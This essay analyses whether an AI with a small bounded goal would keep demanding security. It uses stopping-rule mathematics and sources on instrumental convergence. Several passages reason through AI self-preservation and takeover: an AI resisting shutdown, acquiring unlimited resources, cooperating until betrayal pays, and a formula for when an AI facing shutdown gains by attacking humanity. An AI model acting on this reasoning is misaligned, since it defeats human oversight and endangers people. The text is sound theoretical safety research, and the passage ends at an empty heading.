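# Can an AI's demand for security ever be satisfied?

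## What would it mean for a demand for security to be satisfied?

Security is the protection of something valuable against loss. People, firms and governments all spend resources on it, and political scientists and economists have long asked how they decide when to stop. Writers on artificial intelligence now ask the same question about AI systems. The question matters most for an AI with a small goal. Such an AI needs little to do its job and could leave the rest of the world alone, but it may also want resources to protect itself and what it has done. If it wants unlimited resources for this, its small goal is little reassurance that it will be harmless.

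The online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a page titled *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?* The page's answer is "Probably not". Even an AI whose only task is to keep one car painted red, it argues, could go on putting energy into checking the colour and building defences against anyone with blue paint. To judge that answer, we first need to know what would count as enough security.

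### The terms

Keeping the car red is a bounded goal, meaning an agent can fully achieve it with limited resources, in this case some paint and a garage. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives more serious examples, such as an AI's preference that its makers not retire it. Guarding the car is an instrumental goal, which the AI has only because it helps achieve something else. *Instrumental Convergence*, another page of the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, compares such goals to refuelling, which almost every driver has to do wherever they are going. But a driver stops wanting more fuel when the tank is full, and it is not obvious what the equivalent of a full tank would be for security.

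Security is the probability that an agent, or what it has achieved, survives the threats it faces over a stated period. In *The concept of security*, the political scientist David Baldwin (1997) similarly defined it as "a low probability of damage to acquired values". He preferred to speak of damage because of cases like earthquakes, where a building code makes a city less likely to lose its buildings without making an earthquake less likely. Baldwin also wanted anyone who compares security policies to specify whose security, for which values, how much, against what threats, by what means, at what cost and over what period. For the red car, the owner and the value are easy to name, but the threats are harder.

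Some threats are fixed. Sunlight fades paint and hail chips it, and neither grows stronger because somebody builds a roof. Absolute security is protection against a fixed set of threats of this kind, and it does not depend on how strong anyone else becomes. Relative security depends on the agent's strength compared with that of its rivals. If a second agent wants the car blue, the right height for the wall depends on the length of the other agent's ladder. (Political scientists often use "absolute security" for something different, complete freedom from danger, which Baldwin thought unattainable.)

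Technology affects how much the comparison with rivals matters. A technology is defence-dominant when protecting something with it takes far fewer resources than attacking it. If a lock costs ten dollars to fit and ten thousand to break, the owner doesn't have to worry until a rival has a thousand times the owner's budget. With such a lock, the owner's position starts to look like absolute security even though a rival exists.

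### Three meanings of "enough"

In one sense, an agent has enough security when spending more on it would not reduce any risk. Suppose hail is the only danger to the car and a steel roof stops every hailstone. A second roof adds no protection, so the AI has no reason to build one even if steel is free. This kind of "enough" is the hardest to reach, because the AI has to be certain both that the roof works and that only hail can damage the car. If it thinks there is even a tiny chance that a hailstone gets through, a second roof has some value to it.

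More often, people mean that an agent's demand for security is satisfied, or saturates, when more security would still help but is no longer worth what the agent would have to give up for it. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement gives oxygen as an example of a want that people can satisfy. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, yet hardly anyone keeps a growing stock of canisters at home. Another canister would presumably raise its owner's chance of surviving some accident, but people have better uses for the money and space.

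"Enough" can also mean reaching a threshold that somebody set beforehand. An AI told to make the car red with a probability of at least 0.95 has enough at 0.95, even if it could easily do better. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, contrasts this rule with a score of 1 if at least one car is painted and 0 otherwise. A second painted car adds nothing to this score, but an agent that maximises its expected score still ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance. If it has no reason to save resources, it will always take the better plan. An agent with a threshold of 0.95 has no reason to prefer either plan, because both pass. It may stop at 0.95, but it has no reason to avoid going further, since a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success passes too.

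These meanings are easy to confuse. Someone who hears that the AI "only needs one car" may picture the steel roof, when in fact every extra roof helps the AI a little and only cost could make it stop adding them.

### A rule for stopping

A short calculation gives the point at which demand saturates. Suppose the agent loses an amount V if something destroys it. The hazard is the probability that something destroys or defeats the agent in one period, given that it has survived until then. With no spending on defence the hazard is h0. After the agent spends x units, the hazard is

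h(x) = h0·e^(−kx)

where k measures how well each unit works. This relation between spending and remaining hazard is the agent's cost curve. The exponential form means that each further unit removes the same fraction of whatever danger is left, about 63 per cent when k is 1. Each unit costs the agent c, in the same currency as V. Over one period the agent therefore expects to lose

L(x) = V·h0·e^(−kx) + c·x

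One more unit of defence reduces the expected loss from destruction by V·k·h0·e^(−kx) and adds c to the bill. While the reduction is larger than c, the agent gains by spending. It stops when the two are equal:

V·k·h0·e^(−kx) = c, which gives x* = (1/k)·ln(V·k·h0/c)

If V·k·h0 is no larger than c, even the first unit is a waste, so x* is zero. Baldwin stated the same rule for governments, saying that rational policy-makers put resources into security only as long as the marginal return is greater than in other uses.

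With V = 1, k = 1 and h0 = 0.1, so that an undefended agent has a one in ten chance of destruction, the rule gives these results:

| Cost per unit, c | Stopping point, x* | Hazard that remains | Total cost, c·x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 4.6 | 0.001 | 0.0046 |
| 0.000001 | 11.5 | 0.000001 | 0.0000115 |
| 0 | none | keeps falling | 0 |

The hazard that remains at the stopping point is c/(V·k). An agent that stops at 4.6 units knows it still runs a one in a thousand risk, but it has a better use for the next unit. Arbital's two plans illustrate this. On this curve, raising the chance of survival from 0.999 to 0.9999 takes another 2.3 units and gains the agent 0.0009. If c is 0.001, those units are worth 0.0023 elsewhere and the agent declines, but if c is one millionth, they are worth only 0.0000023 elsewhere and it goes ahead.

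When c = 0, the agent has no stopping point. Each unit lowers the expected loss by less than the one before, but always by something, so the loss never reaches a minimum. If the agent runs out of steel, it will have to stop, but its demand for security will still be unsatisfied.

For any positive c, the logarithm in the formula makes demand grow slowly as defence gets cheaper. When defence becomes a thousand times cheaper, the agent buys only two and a half times as much. This slow growth depends on the exponential curve. If the hazard instead falls as h0/(1 + x), so that each unit removes a smaller fraction of the remaining danger than the last, the agent stops at √(V·h0/c) − 1 units. The same two values of c then give 9 units and about 315. Nobody knows which curve an advanced AI would face, and it probably differs from one threat to another.

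The effectiveness of the defences also matters. With c still at 0.001 on the exponential curve, an agent with very effective defences (k = 10) stops at 0.7 units, while one with poor defences (k = 0.1) continues to 23. An agent with nearly useless defences (k = 0.01) devotes nothing to them, because not even the first unit is worthwhile. Better protection can therefore reduce the demand for protection, which makes defence-dominant technology relevant to getting such an agent to stop.

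### What the cost consists in

The rule depends on c being more than zero. Here c is an opportunity cost, meaning what the agent gives up, by its own goals, when it spends a resource on security, rather than the resource's market price. A government that puts a ton of steel into a border wall can't use it to build a bridge or a hospital. But once the red-car AI has a red car and enough paint in the garage for the next coat, it has no other use that it values for a further ton of steel, so c is about zero even if steel is scarce and expensive for everybody else.

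This result counts against the hope that an AI with a small goal will demand little. A bounded goal limits what the AI needs for its task, but it also removes the competing uses for resources that would have made the AI stop guarding. An AI that wanted as many red cars as possible would stop fortifying each car sooner, because steel used for fortification couldn't be used to make more cars. It would still take all the steel, though, so people who wanted some would fare about as badly with either AI.

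A positive c has to come from something the agent values besides security, such as avoiding effort or leaving resources for others. Even a very small weight on such a value makes the amount of security it demands finite, though with a weight of one millionth that amount may still be more than others would like.

The rule covers only a single period, but risk accumulates over many. It also assumes that the hazard depends only on the agent's own spending, which suits hail better than a rival who can find ways around the agent's defenses.

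### Hobbes and Wolfers

The worry that security might have no natural limit is much older than computers. Thomas Hobbes described it in 1651, in the chapter of *Leviathan* called *Of the Difference of Manners*. He thought that people have a "restless desire of power after power" that ends only when they die. He explained this desire by insecurity, though readers often take the line as a comment on greed. A man may be able to live with moderate power, he wrote, and still seek more because he cannot otherwise assure the means to live well that he already has. Such a man has a bounded goal but makes an unbounded effort to keep it safe, since people want, in Hobbes's account, to enjoy a thing and also to secure forever the way to their future desires.

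Hobbes's man has a low c in the stopping rule, because power is useful for nearly everything he might want and he gives up little by accumulating it for protection. His security is also relative. In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes declines to say how many people must band together to be safe, because the number depends on how they compare with the enemy they fear.

Hobbes thought, however, that some kings do finish the search. In the eleventh chapter, he wrote that kings work to assure their power by laws at home and wars abroad, "and when that is done" they come to desire fame, ease or flattery. For everybody else, he thought the way out was a common power, which fear of death and love of comfort incline people to obey. *Safety and Security*, a law-journal article, quotes a passage of *The Elements of Law* in which Hobbes allowed a man to count himself secure when he can foresee no violence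 that the sovereign's power could not deter. This sets a threshold for security that the man reaches through the sovereign's power rather than his own strength.

Three centuries later, the Yale political scientist Arnold Wolfers objected to the way American commentators invoked national security as if it were a plain instruction. In *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol* (1952), he argued that a nation can have more or less security, just as it can have more or less wealth. Baldwin quotes an American general of the period, Jacob Devers, who held that a half-secure country was not secure at all. If security is all or nothing and no country can be completely secure, there is no point at which to stop seeking more. Wolfers, by contrast, thought that a line somewhere divides "too-little" security from "too-much", because each increase requires the nation to give up other things it values,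 and "by something like the economic law of diminishing returns" the gain at some point no longer makes up for the sacrifice.

Wolfers had evidence that nations behave this way. Parliaments quarrel over arms budgets even when nobody doubts that more arms would bring more security, because voters feel the taxes and the cuts in social benefits. He expected nations to keep their defense effort at the lowest level they consider adequate. This restraint is what c represents, and it comes from the many other things citizens want. An agent with one small goal has no such competing wants.

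He also saw what could push the stopping point outward. One cause is fear, since nobody can measure the chance of a future attack objectively and nations in the same situation judge it very differently. After the First World War France demanded further guarantees against Germany, and other members of the League of Nations suspected hysteria. In 1923 France occupied the Ruhr, which Wolfers took as an example of a state that wanted only to keep what it had and acted much like a conqueror. (In the exponential model, an agent that overestimates h0 tenfold buys 2.3 units too many. France's error, if it was one, cost rather more.)

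The other cause is that the state has more and more to guard. Wolfers observed that a state acquires bases and security zones to protect its earlier possessions, and then has to protect those too. Each acquisition raises V, and x* rises with it. He thought that this process, carried to its logical conclusion, would continue until the state dominated the world. He doubted that even this would end the ruler's insecurity, because the threats would then be internal and probably worse.

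## Why would an agent with a limited goal keep seeking security?

The state Wolfers describes sets out to keep what it has and ends up trying to dominate the world. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, two early writers on the motives of advanced AI, argued that a machine could do the same without fear or ambition, as long as it had a goal and enough skill at pursuing it.

### The argument

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, Omohundro asked his audience to imagine a chess-playing robot. He counted a system as intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, however it was built. A robot can't play chess while it is switched off, so an intelligent one would try to stop people from switching it off. It would also copy itself onto other machines and try to acquire space, time, matter and energy, because these help with almost any goal and the robot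 has no built-in reason to mind whom it hurts. The paper behind the talk, *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), calls self-protection and the acquisition of resources "drives", meaning tendencies that an AI will have unless somebody deliberately counteracts them.

Omohundro also thought that an AI able to redesign itself would look further ahead than an animal or a firm does. Competition pushes animals and firms to fix only the weaknesses that some competitor is exploiting now, but an AI that inspects its own design can consider every weakness it might have. Omohundro was talking about flaws in the AI's reasoning, and only those that would not take too many resources to repair. If the AI treated outside threats the same way, it would prepare for attackers that nobody has seen yet.

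Chess is an awkward example of a limited goal, because a robot that wants to play as much chess as possible always has another game to play. If it only had to win once, it would need to survive until checkmate, but surviving longer wouldn't help it achieve its goal.

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent has a reason to survive if its goal extends some way into the future and it could still help achieve that goal, even if it doesn't value its own life. For software that can copy itself, it may not matter which copy survives, as long as something with the same goal does.

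Bostrom argued that a superintelligence, an AI with far greater powers of reasoning than any human, would have reasons to harvest the rest of the cosmos even if it cared only about what happens on its home planet. It could use the extra resources to build computers that work out better uses for the planet, and to build ever stronger defences around it. Once the AI can build a single von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that makes copies of itself from the material it finds, it can colonise a large part of the observable universe with little more than the resources needed for the first launch. Each further defence may bring much less benefit than the last, but building it can still be worthwhile because the effort required also falls.

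Impatience might seem to put a stop to this, since an AI that discounts the future cares very little about resources it will obtain in a hundred million years. Bostrom replied in a footnote that it would care equally little about the cost of getting them. In symbols, if a probe launched after t years costs a and brings in b, an agent with discount rate r compares a·e^(−rt) with b·e^(−rt), and whichever is larger at the start is larger at every later date. (The resources arrive some time after the launch, which reduces b by a constant factor but doesn't change the pattern.)

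Another of Bostrom's footnotes describes an AI that has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could test whether they meet the specification, then test again to be doubly sure, and continue as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. Bostrom specifies that the AI does this if acquiring the resources has no relevant downside for it, which is the stopping rule with the downside set to zero.

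Bostrom concluded that an AI whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate potential threats if it could. He noted that people might be threats and are certainly physical resources. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he went on to outline an argument for fearing that existential catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow quotes and disputes the book in *Instrumental Divergence*.

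Applied to an agent with a bounded goal, the argument has four premises:

1. Something could still undo what the agent has achieved.
2. More resources would make this less likely.
3. The agent gives up little that it values when it acquires them.
4. The attempt to acquire them does not put the achievement in greater danger.

Bostrom himself listed cases in which the argument doesn't hold. An agent that needs a lot of resources to travel through space may find that expansion isn't worthwhile, and one that arrives late may find that others have already taken everything within reach. He also admitted that nobody fully understands how a superintelligence would act if it couldn't rule out others like it. His clearest case for unlimited acquisition is therefore an agent with no serious rivals. This is a little odd as an argument about security, because such an agent has the fewest enemies. It would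 be defending itself against accidents, its own malfunctions and enemies it has never met.

### Three ways to stay unsatisfied

In the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe three ways an AI could keep wanting more. One, which has nothing to do with security, is that an AI may have many wants, of which just one can never be satisfied. A person can have enough oxygen and still want to keep improving the world, so they always have a use for more resources.

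The supplement adds that an AI with complicated goals is more likely to have at least one want that can never be satisfied. If it has twenty independent wants, each with a 90 per cent chance of being satiable, the chance that all twenty are is only 12 per cent. But the same arithmetic applies to wants that would hold the AI back. If each of the twenty has a 10 per cent chance of being for something that plunder would spoil, such as wilderness or human company, the AI has an 88 per cent chance of having at least one such want. That want might be too weak to make much difference.

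An AI may also never be certain that it has achieved its goal, in which case it would rather keep using the universe's resources to become slightly more confident. In Bostrom's paperclip example, the AI keeps testing because it doubts its own count. It wants knowledge more than security, since nobody is attacking the paperclips, but the mathematics is much the same because each test removes part of the remaining doubt. The two motives overlap when the AI wonders whether a threat has already struck, for example whether somebody repainted the car last night and tampered with the camera.

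An AI with a limited goal could keep seeking security if that goal is to defend something until the end of time. It would want to gather matter and build defences in case distant aliens arrive millions of years from now. Much depends on how long the defence must last. If the AI only had to guard a car until Friday, it would not need to prepare for aliens.

Yudkowsky and Soares also have an argument that doesn't depend on these routes. They think even an AI content with one solar system would probably be fatal to humans, because it would begin by extracting the Earth's resources and have no particular reason to spare anyone. A limit on the demand for security would therefore not be enough to make an AI safe if its other wants are large, though it could remove most of the danger from an AI whose other wants are small.

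### From useful to catastrophic

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad distinguishes three claims that he thinks arguments like Bostrom's conflate. "Goal Realization" is the claim that things such as power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that many agents are likely to pursue such things. "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" adds that they will pursue them so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. In Gallow's more ordinary example, being a billionaire might help him, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money.

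Both examples challenge the premise that the agent gives up little, and both work because the people in them want many things. The red-car AI wants only one thing, so the bank robbery is a weak objection to the thought experiment, though a much stronger one to the assumption that real AI systems will be like the red-car AI.

One reply to Gallow's point about costs is that a superintelligence could acquire resources at a far lower cost than people can. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so calling the costs low already assumes something about the agent's desires. That seems right, because the falling cost Bostrom describes is measured in matter and energy, and leaves out any dislike the agent might have of expansion itself. But an AI that cares only about its car has no such dislike.

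The other reply is that training could leave an AI with badly wrong values without anyone noticing. Thorstad accepts that trainers sometimes reward the wrong thing and that a goal can generalise badly. In one example, a simple system trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys instead, and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But he doubts the error would be large enough to make an AI dangerous, since the AI would have to give far too little weight to the disempowerment of humans, or want something else so much that it outweighs everything else. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether as a superintelligence it would infect all living people with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about motives, because a system can know what people find monstrous without caring about it. Thorstad also concedes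 that an AI planning to disempower humanity would be unlikely to tell anyone.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to settle the matter with a 2021 theorem, which Thorstad examines. They model the world as a network of states, each with a reward. The agent can accept being shut down, which leaves it in one state for good, or enter a room with several states to move between. Turner and colleagues then shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way. Entering the room is better in more of the shuffles, because a room with several states has more chances of containing a high reward. In that sense, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

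Thorstad responds by replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can never leave and can only do something like count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. We must either accept this as an easy way to make AI harmless or, if we think a clever agent would recognise that all those states are much the same, admit that counting states was a poor guide to begin with. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values it has, and that the shuffled ones matter only if it could easily have ended up with them. His criticism of the theorem is fair, but it does little to reassure us about the red-car AI, which avoids shutdown so that it can guard its car.

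### Agents with unknown goals

Gallow assumes that we know nothing about what a superintelligence wants. He draws its desires at random, so that we have no reason to expect it to prefer any one possible world to another, and works out what it is likely to do. He finds that it is equally likely to prefer either of two actions, but that when it has three or more to choose from, it is more likely to choose some than others.

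The agent has, for example, a bias towards actions that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes W, weighted by their probabilities P(W). If those values are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected utility has a standard deviation of

σ·√(ΣP(W)²)

An action with a certain outcome has the full spread, σ, while an action with four equally likely outcomes has half that. The wider the spread, the more likely the action is to be the best available, and also the worst. Gallow finds two further biases, towards keeping present desires and towards actions that allow more choices later.

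He stresses that these biases guarantee very little. In an example with three actions, the agent chooses the favoured one 38 per cent of the time and the others 33 and 29 per cent. The biases don't always favour security either. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. A bias towards having more choices later favours Russian roulette. Eliminating humanity might also leave a great deal to chance, because the result could depend on how people respond.

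The red-car AI's desires are not random, however, and once we know them, we can say much more about what would help it. Gallow gives the example of an AI with a different limited goal, to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would only delay the delivery. Once the milk has arrived, nobody can make the delivery later. The AI could keep checking that it had delivered the milk, but it would have nothing left to defend. The red-car AI never reaches that point, because someone could always repaint the car tomorrow.

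In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) responded to Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper by trying to defend the true part of the claim about power. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities for them. If one position offers everything that another does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the position widens the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will take some risk to reach it. Survival typically has this advantage over destruction, because a destroyed agent can only do nothing, and a surviving agent has that option as well as others.

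But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still reliably indicate which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. With ten possible outcomes, his proof compares two positions. In the first, the agent can rule out any single outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any single outcome to 3/12 and leave the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that finds one outcome terrible and the others perfect does better in the first position, with an expected utility of 1 against 11/12. An agent that wants one outcome and finds the rest worthless does better in the second, with 1/4 against 1/9.

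An AI that wants its car to be red, and whose car is already red, is much like the agent that finds nearly everything perfect. Most futures suit it, so it wants the power to prevent the few bad ones. It doesn't need the power to bring about something rare and wonderful, but preventing every possible repainting might still take a lot of power.

Tarsney expects predictions of power-seeking to work better for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such power helps with almost every goal. He makes exceptions for agents whose prospects are already very good without it and for agents that would have to risk or give up a great deal to get it. He thinks that in a world with many powerful parties, like the present one, pursuing power usually carries great risks and rules out pleasant alternatives such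 as a quiet private life. An AI that only wants a red car, and already has one and a decent garage, could easily have prospects so good that it has little reason to seek power.

### The danger of trying

Seizing resources can itself put the car in danger. People don't like losing their steel, and they may try to destroy the AI that took it and repaint the car while they're at it. Suppose that an AI which leaves everybody alone keeps its car red with probability q over the whole period it cares about. If it tries to take over, it succeeds with probability s and then keeps the car red with probability r, but if it fails, it loses the car. The attempt improves its chances only if

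s·r > q

The largest chance of failure it can accept is then 1 − q/r. With r at 0.9999, this gives:

| Chance of keeping the car red if it leaves others alone, q | Largest acceptable chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.99 | 1% |
| 0.999 | 0.09% |
| 0.9999 | 0 |

An AI that is already fairly safe has to be very sure of winning before it attacks. An AI at the top of the table has much less to lose. If people plan to switch it off on Friday and scrap the car, its chance of getting what it wants without attacking (q) is close to zero, so it might as well gamble on an attack, even though it will probably lose.

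Resistance is less of a deterrent to an AI that is only checking its work. If Bostrom's AI just had to make 32 paperclips, and it has made them, people who resist it can't change that. They can only stop it from running more tests, so the AI risks losing only the slight increase in certainty that those tests would have given it.

The objection fails when the AI is strong enough to take over with little risk of failure. A takeover with a one in a million chance of failure would improve the AI's chances even if q were already 0.9998. Bostrom expected good behaviour to end this way. He wrote that an AI may cooperate for as long as cooperation serves its goal best, but that its conduct would change at once if destroying humanity came to serve the goal better.

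I think q rises with s to some extent, because an AI strong enough to defeat humanity safely has less to fear from it. But q covers the whole period that the AI cares about. People who are harmless today could be dangerous in fifty years, particularly if they build a competing AI, so an agent with a temporary lead has some reason to use it while it lasts. Bostrom's probes would also head for places where, as far as anyone knows, nobody lives who could resist them.

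Bostrom's footnotes give reasons why even a very strong agent might hesitate. It might suspect that it lives in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence, and its actions would then depend on its guesses about the simulation. An agent that rules alone but isn't sure of staying stable might also avoid technologies that could threaten it from within, much as a world government might avoid developing anything that would help rebels.

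## Does a small risk in every period force an endless effort?

An agent that follows the single-period stopping rule accepts some remaining risk, such as the one in a thousand chance of destruction in the earlier example. That is sensible for one year, but the agent faces the same chance every following year. If it wants its car to stay red for a very long time, it has to care about the total risk over all those years.

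### How risk accumulates

To survive T periods, the agent has to survive each of them in turn. If h_t is the hazard in period t, its chance of lasting that long is

S(T) = (1 − h_1)·(1 − h_2)· … ·(1 − h_T)

When the hazard is always h, the chance of surviving T periods is (1 − h)^T. With a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, the agent has a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 0.005 per cent chance of lasting 10,000. Cutting the hazard to a tenth only makes these times ten times as long, so the agent then has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years.

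A constant hazard, however small, leaves no chance of surviving forever. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) found that a species, a civilisation or a computer file has such a chance only if the hazard keeps falling towards zero. It must fall fast enough that the hazards, added together over infinitely many periods, come to a finite sum.

The proof is short. Since 1 − h is never more than e^(−h), S(T) is never more than e^(−(h_1 + … + h_T)), which shrinks to nothing if the sum grows without limit. In the other direction, the chance that something ever destroys the agent is at most the sum of the hazards. If that sum is finite, there comes a time when the hazards still ahead add up to less than one, and from then on the agent has a real chance of never losing. (It also has a real chance of getting that far, provided that no single hazard is a certainty.)

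Suppose the hazard in year t is 0.01·0.9^t, counting from zero, so it starts at 1 per cent and falls by a tenth every year. The hazards add up to 0.1, and the agent has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving forever. Eubanks expresses such results as "years at risk". By that measure, the agent's total danger equals ten years at its starting hazard of 1 per cent.

Now suppose a second agent faces a hazard of 0.01/t in period t, counting from one. Its hazard also starts at 1 per cent and falls towards zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, so its chance of surviving forever is zero. Even so, for more than 12,000 periods it is more likely to be alive than the first agent. It has an 87 per cent chance of surviving a million periods, and its chances don't drop to one half until about 10^30 periods. The difference between the two agents matters only if the goal is to survive more or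 less literally forever.

Lindy's law gives a realistic example of a hazard that falls as 1/t. It is the observation that the expected remaining life of technologies and other things that don't wear out is proportional to their age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long detectable signs of alien technology might last, shows that lifetimes then follow a power law. If something of age t lasts another a·t on average, its hazard is (1 + 1/a)/t. With a = 1, an institution that has lasted a century will last another century on average, but it has only a one in four chance of lasting that long, because a few very long survivors pull up the average. An agent under Lindy's law is certain to fail eventually, even though its risk of failure falls every year.

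### What a longer guarantee costs

Suppose an agent starts with a hazard of 1 per cent in each period (h0) and wants a total risk of at most 1 per cent (ε) over T periods. The total risk is never more than the sum of the hazards, so holding each hazard at ε/T is enough. That is one in 100,000 per period for 1,000 periods, and one in 100 million for a million periods.

If defence cuts the hazard exponentially, the agent needs h0·e^(−kx) = ε/T, which gives

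x = ln(h0·T/ε)/k

per period. If the hazard falls only as h0/(1 + x), the agent needs x = h0·T/ε − 1. The table compares these with an intermediate curve and with a case in which the agent can't remove part of the hazard at all.

| Hazard after spending x | Spending per period, 1,000 periods | Spending per period, 1,000,000 periods |
|---|---|---|
| h0·e^(−kx) | 6.9/k | 13.8/k |
| h0/(1 + x)² | 31 | 999 |
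| h0/(1 + x) | 999 | 999,999 |
| Never below 1 in 10,000 | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |

To make its guarantee last a thousand times longer, an agent has to double its spending per period on the exponential curve, but increase it about a thousandfold on the slow curve. Two agents with the same modest goal and the same caution could therefore need very different amounts of resources, depending on which curve describes their defensive technology.

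Both kinds of curve appear in ordinary economics. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) builds on Gordon and Loeb's 2002 model of how much an organisation should spend on defending against hackers. An attack succeeds with probability v if the organisation invests nothing further. If it invests z, the probability becomes either v/(az + 1)^b or v^(az + 1), where a and b measure how well the investment works. The first expression is the slow curve when a and b are both 1, and the second is the exponential curve with k equal to a·ln(1/v).

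Gordon and Loeb showed that, on either curve, an organisation should never invest more than 1/e (about 37 per cent) of its expected loss. This limits only what the investor gives up, as the investor values it, so it is less reassuring in an AI than it may seem. The red-car AI, which has almost no other use for steel, could take a huge amount of it and stay well within the limit. The result also applies only to an investor who weighs the investment against the expected loss, not to an agent that has set itself a target of 1 per cent over a million periods.

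The table assumes that the agent has to buy all its defence again each period, as it would with guards' wages, but defences such as walls last longer. In the version of the model that Callegaro and colleagues use, protection loses a fixed fraction of its strength each period as technology moves on. If that fraction is 2 per cent and k is 1, an agent that wants a million safe periods needs to build 13.8 units once. After that, its effort is endless but limited to replacing about 0.28 units each period.

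The exponential curve is a good approximation for at least one real danger. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in the south-western Netherlands in February 1953, *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (van Dantzig, 1956) treated the height of the dikes as a problem of weighing costs against risk. According to TU Delft's *Optimization Example*, high water levels along the Dutch coast roughly follow an exponential distribution, so each extra metre of dike removes the same fraction of the remaining chance that the sea will come over the top. This case is simpler than defending against an opponent who looks for weak spots in the dike.

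The last row of the table is the worst case for an agent that insists on its target. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that natural disasters have less than a one in 870,000 chance per year of ending humanity. If the true risk were that high and nobody could lower it, no amount of spending could give humanity a 99 per cent chance of surviving for more than about 8,700 years.

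An irreducible hazard can also be a reason to do less. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, argue that making more copies has no advantage once most of the danger comes from causes of failure that all the copies share. An agent in that position might stop because further effort is pointless, even though it is far from satisfied. But it would need to be confident that the hazard is irreducible. Otherwise, it might put the same resources into research on how to remove the hazard.

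### When there is no final date

An agent that wants its car red forever can't use this method, because ε/T shrinks to zero as T grows. It has to divide its 1 per cent of acceptable risk among infinitely many periods, giving later periods smaller and smaller shares. It could make the shares proportional to 1/t², since these add up to a finite sum. On the exponential curve, its spending in period t is then

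x_t = (0.5 + 2·ln t)/k

The AI spends 14.3/k in the thousandth period and 28.1/k in the millionth, and it never stops adding to its defences. But over the next million periods, it has to raise its spending per period by only 1.4/k. It could spend a little less by accepting a lower, but still positive, chance of surviving forever. If its spending grows only as (ln t)/k, however, the hazard falls as h0/t and the sum of the hazards is infinite again.

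Sandberg and Armstrong proved much the same thing about backups. If each copy has an independent probability μ of being destroyed in each period, and the agent replaces the copies it loses, the chance of losing all N copies in the same period is μ^N. The risk therefore falls exponentially with the number of copies. They showed that the agent has a chance of surviving forever if the number of copies grows as the logarithm of time, with a base between 1 and 1/μ. If μ is 0.1, for example, the agent could add one copy each time its age increased fivefold, which would mean adding eight copies in the first million periods.

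An agent on the slow curve, by contrast, has to spend about 1.6 million units in the thousandth period and 1.6 trillion in the millionth, with the same shares of risk. Even if it accepts a much lower chance of success, its spending has to grow faster than t. Sandberg and Armstrong point out that nothing made of matter can grow faster than the cube of time for long, because it can't spread faster than light, and that the accelerating expansion of the universe eventually stops even that growth. The agent would have a reason to send out Bostrom's probes as soon as possible, but it would still run out of matter eventually.

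The exponential curve helps less if the agent has more to protect each year. *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* criticizes van Dantzig's solution on this point, because it returned the chance of a flood to the same level after each investment. When the economy behind the dike grows, the chance of a flood has to keep falling to hold the expected damage steady. If the value grows by a constant percentage each year, the dike has to rise by a constant amount each year, which is much faster than logarithmic growth. A bounded goal, such as having one red car, does make an agent easier to satisfy in this respect, because the agent doesn't have more to protect each year, unlike Wolfers's state with its growing possessions.

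All of this takes the agent's target as given, and a guarantee that lasts forever might not be worth its price. Suppose that each period with a red car is worth 1 to the agent, each unit of defence costs c, and the agent cares about distant periods as much as near ones. If it spends the same x in every period, it can expect a total value of (1 − c·x)/h(x). On the exponential curve, this is highest at

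x = 1/c − 1/k

With c at 0.001 and k at 1, the agent chooses 999 units, compared with 4.6 under the single-period rule. It gives up 99.9 per cent of the value of every period to have more periods. Discounting the future or working to a deadline would greatly reduce this figure, but an agent that does neither would put nearly everything it can spare into security.

### Can a civilisation become safe fast enough?

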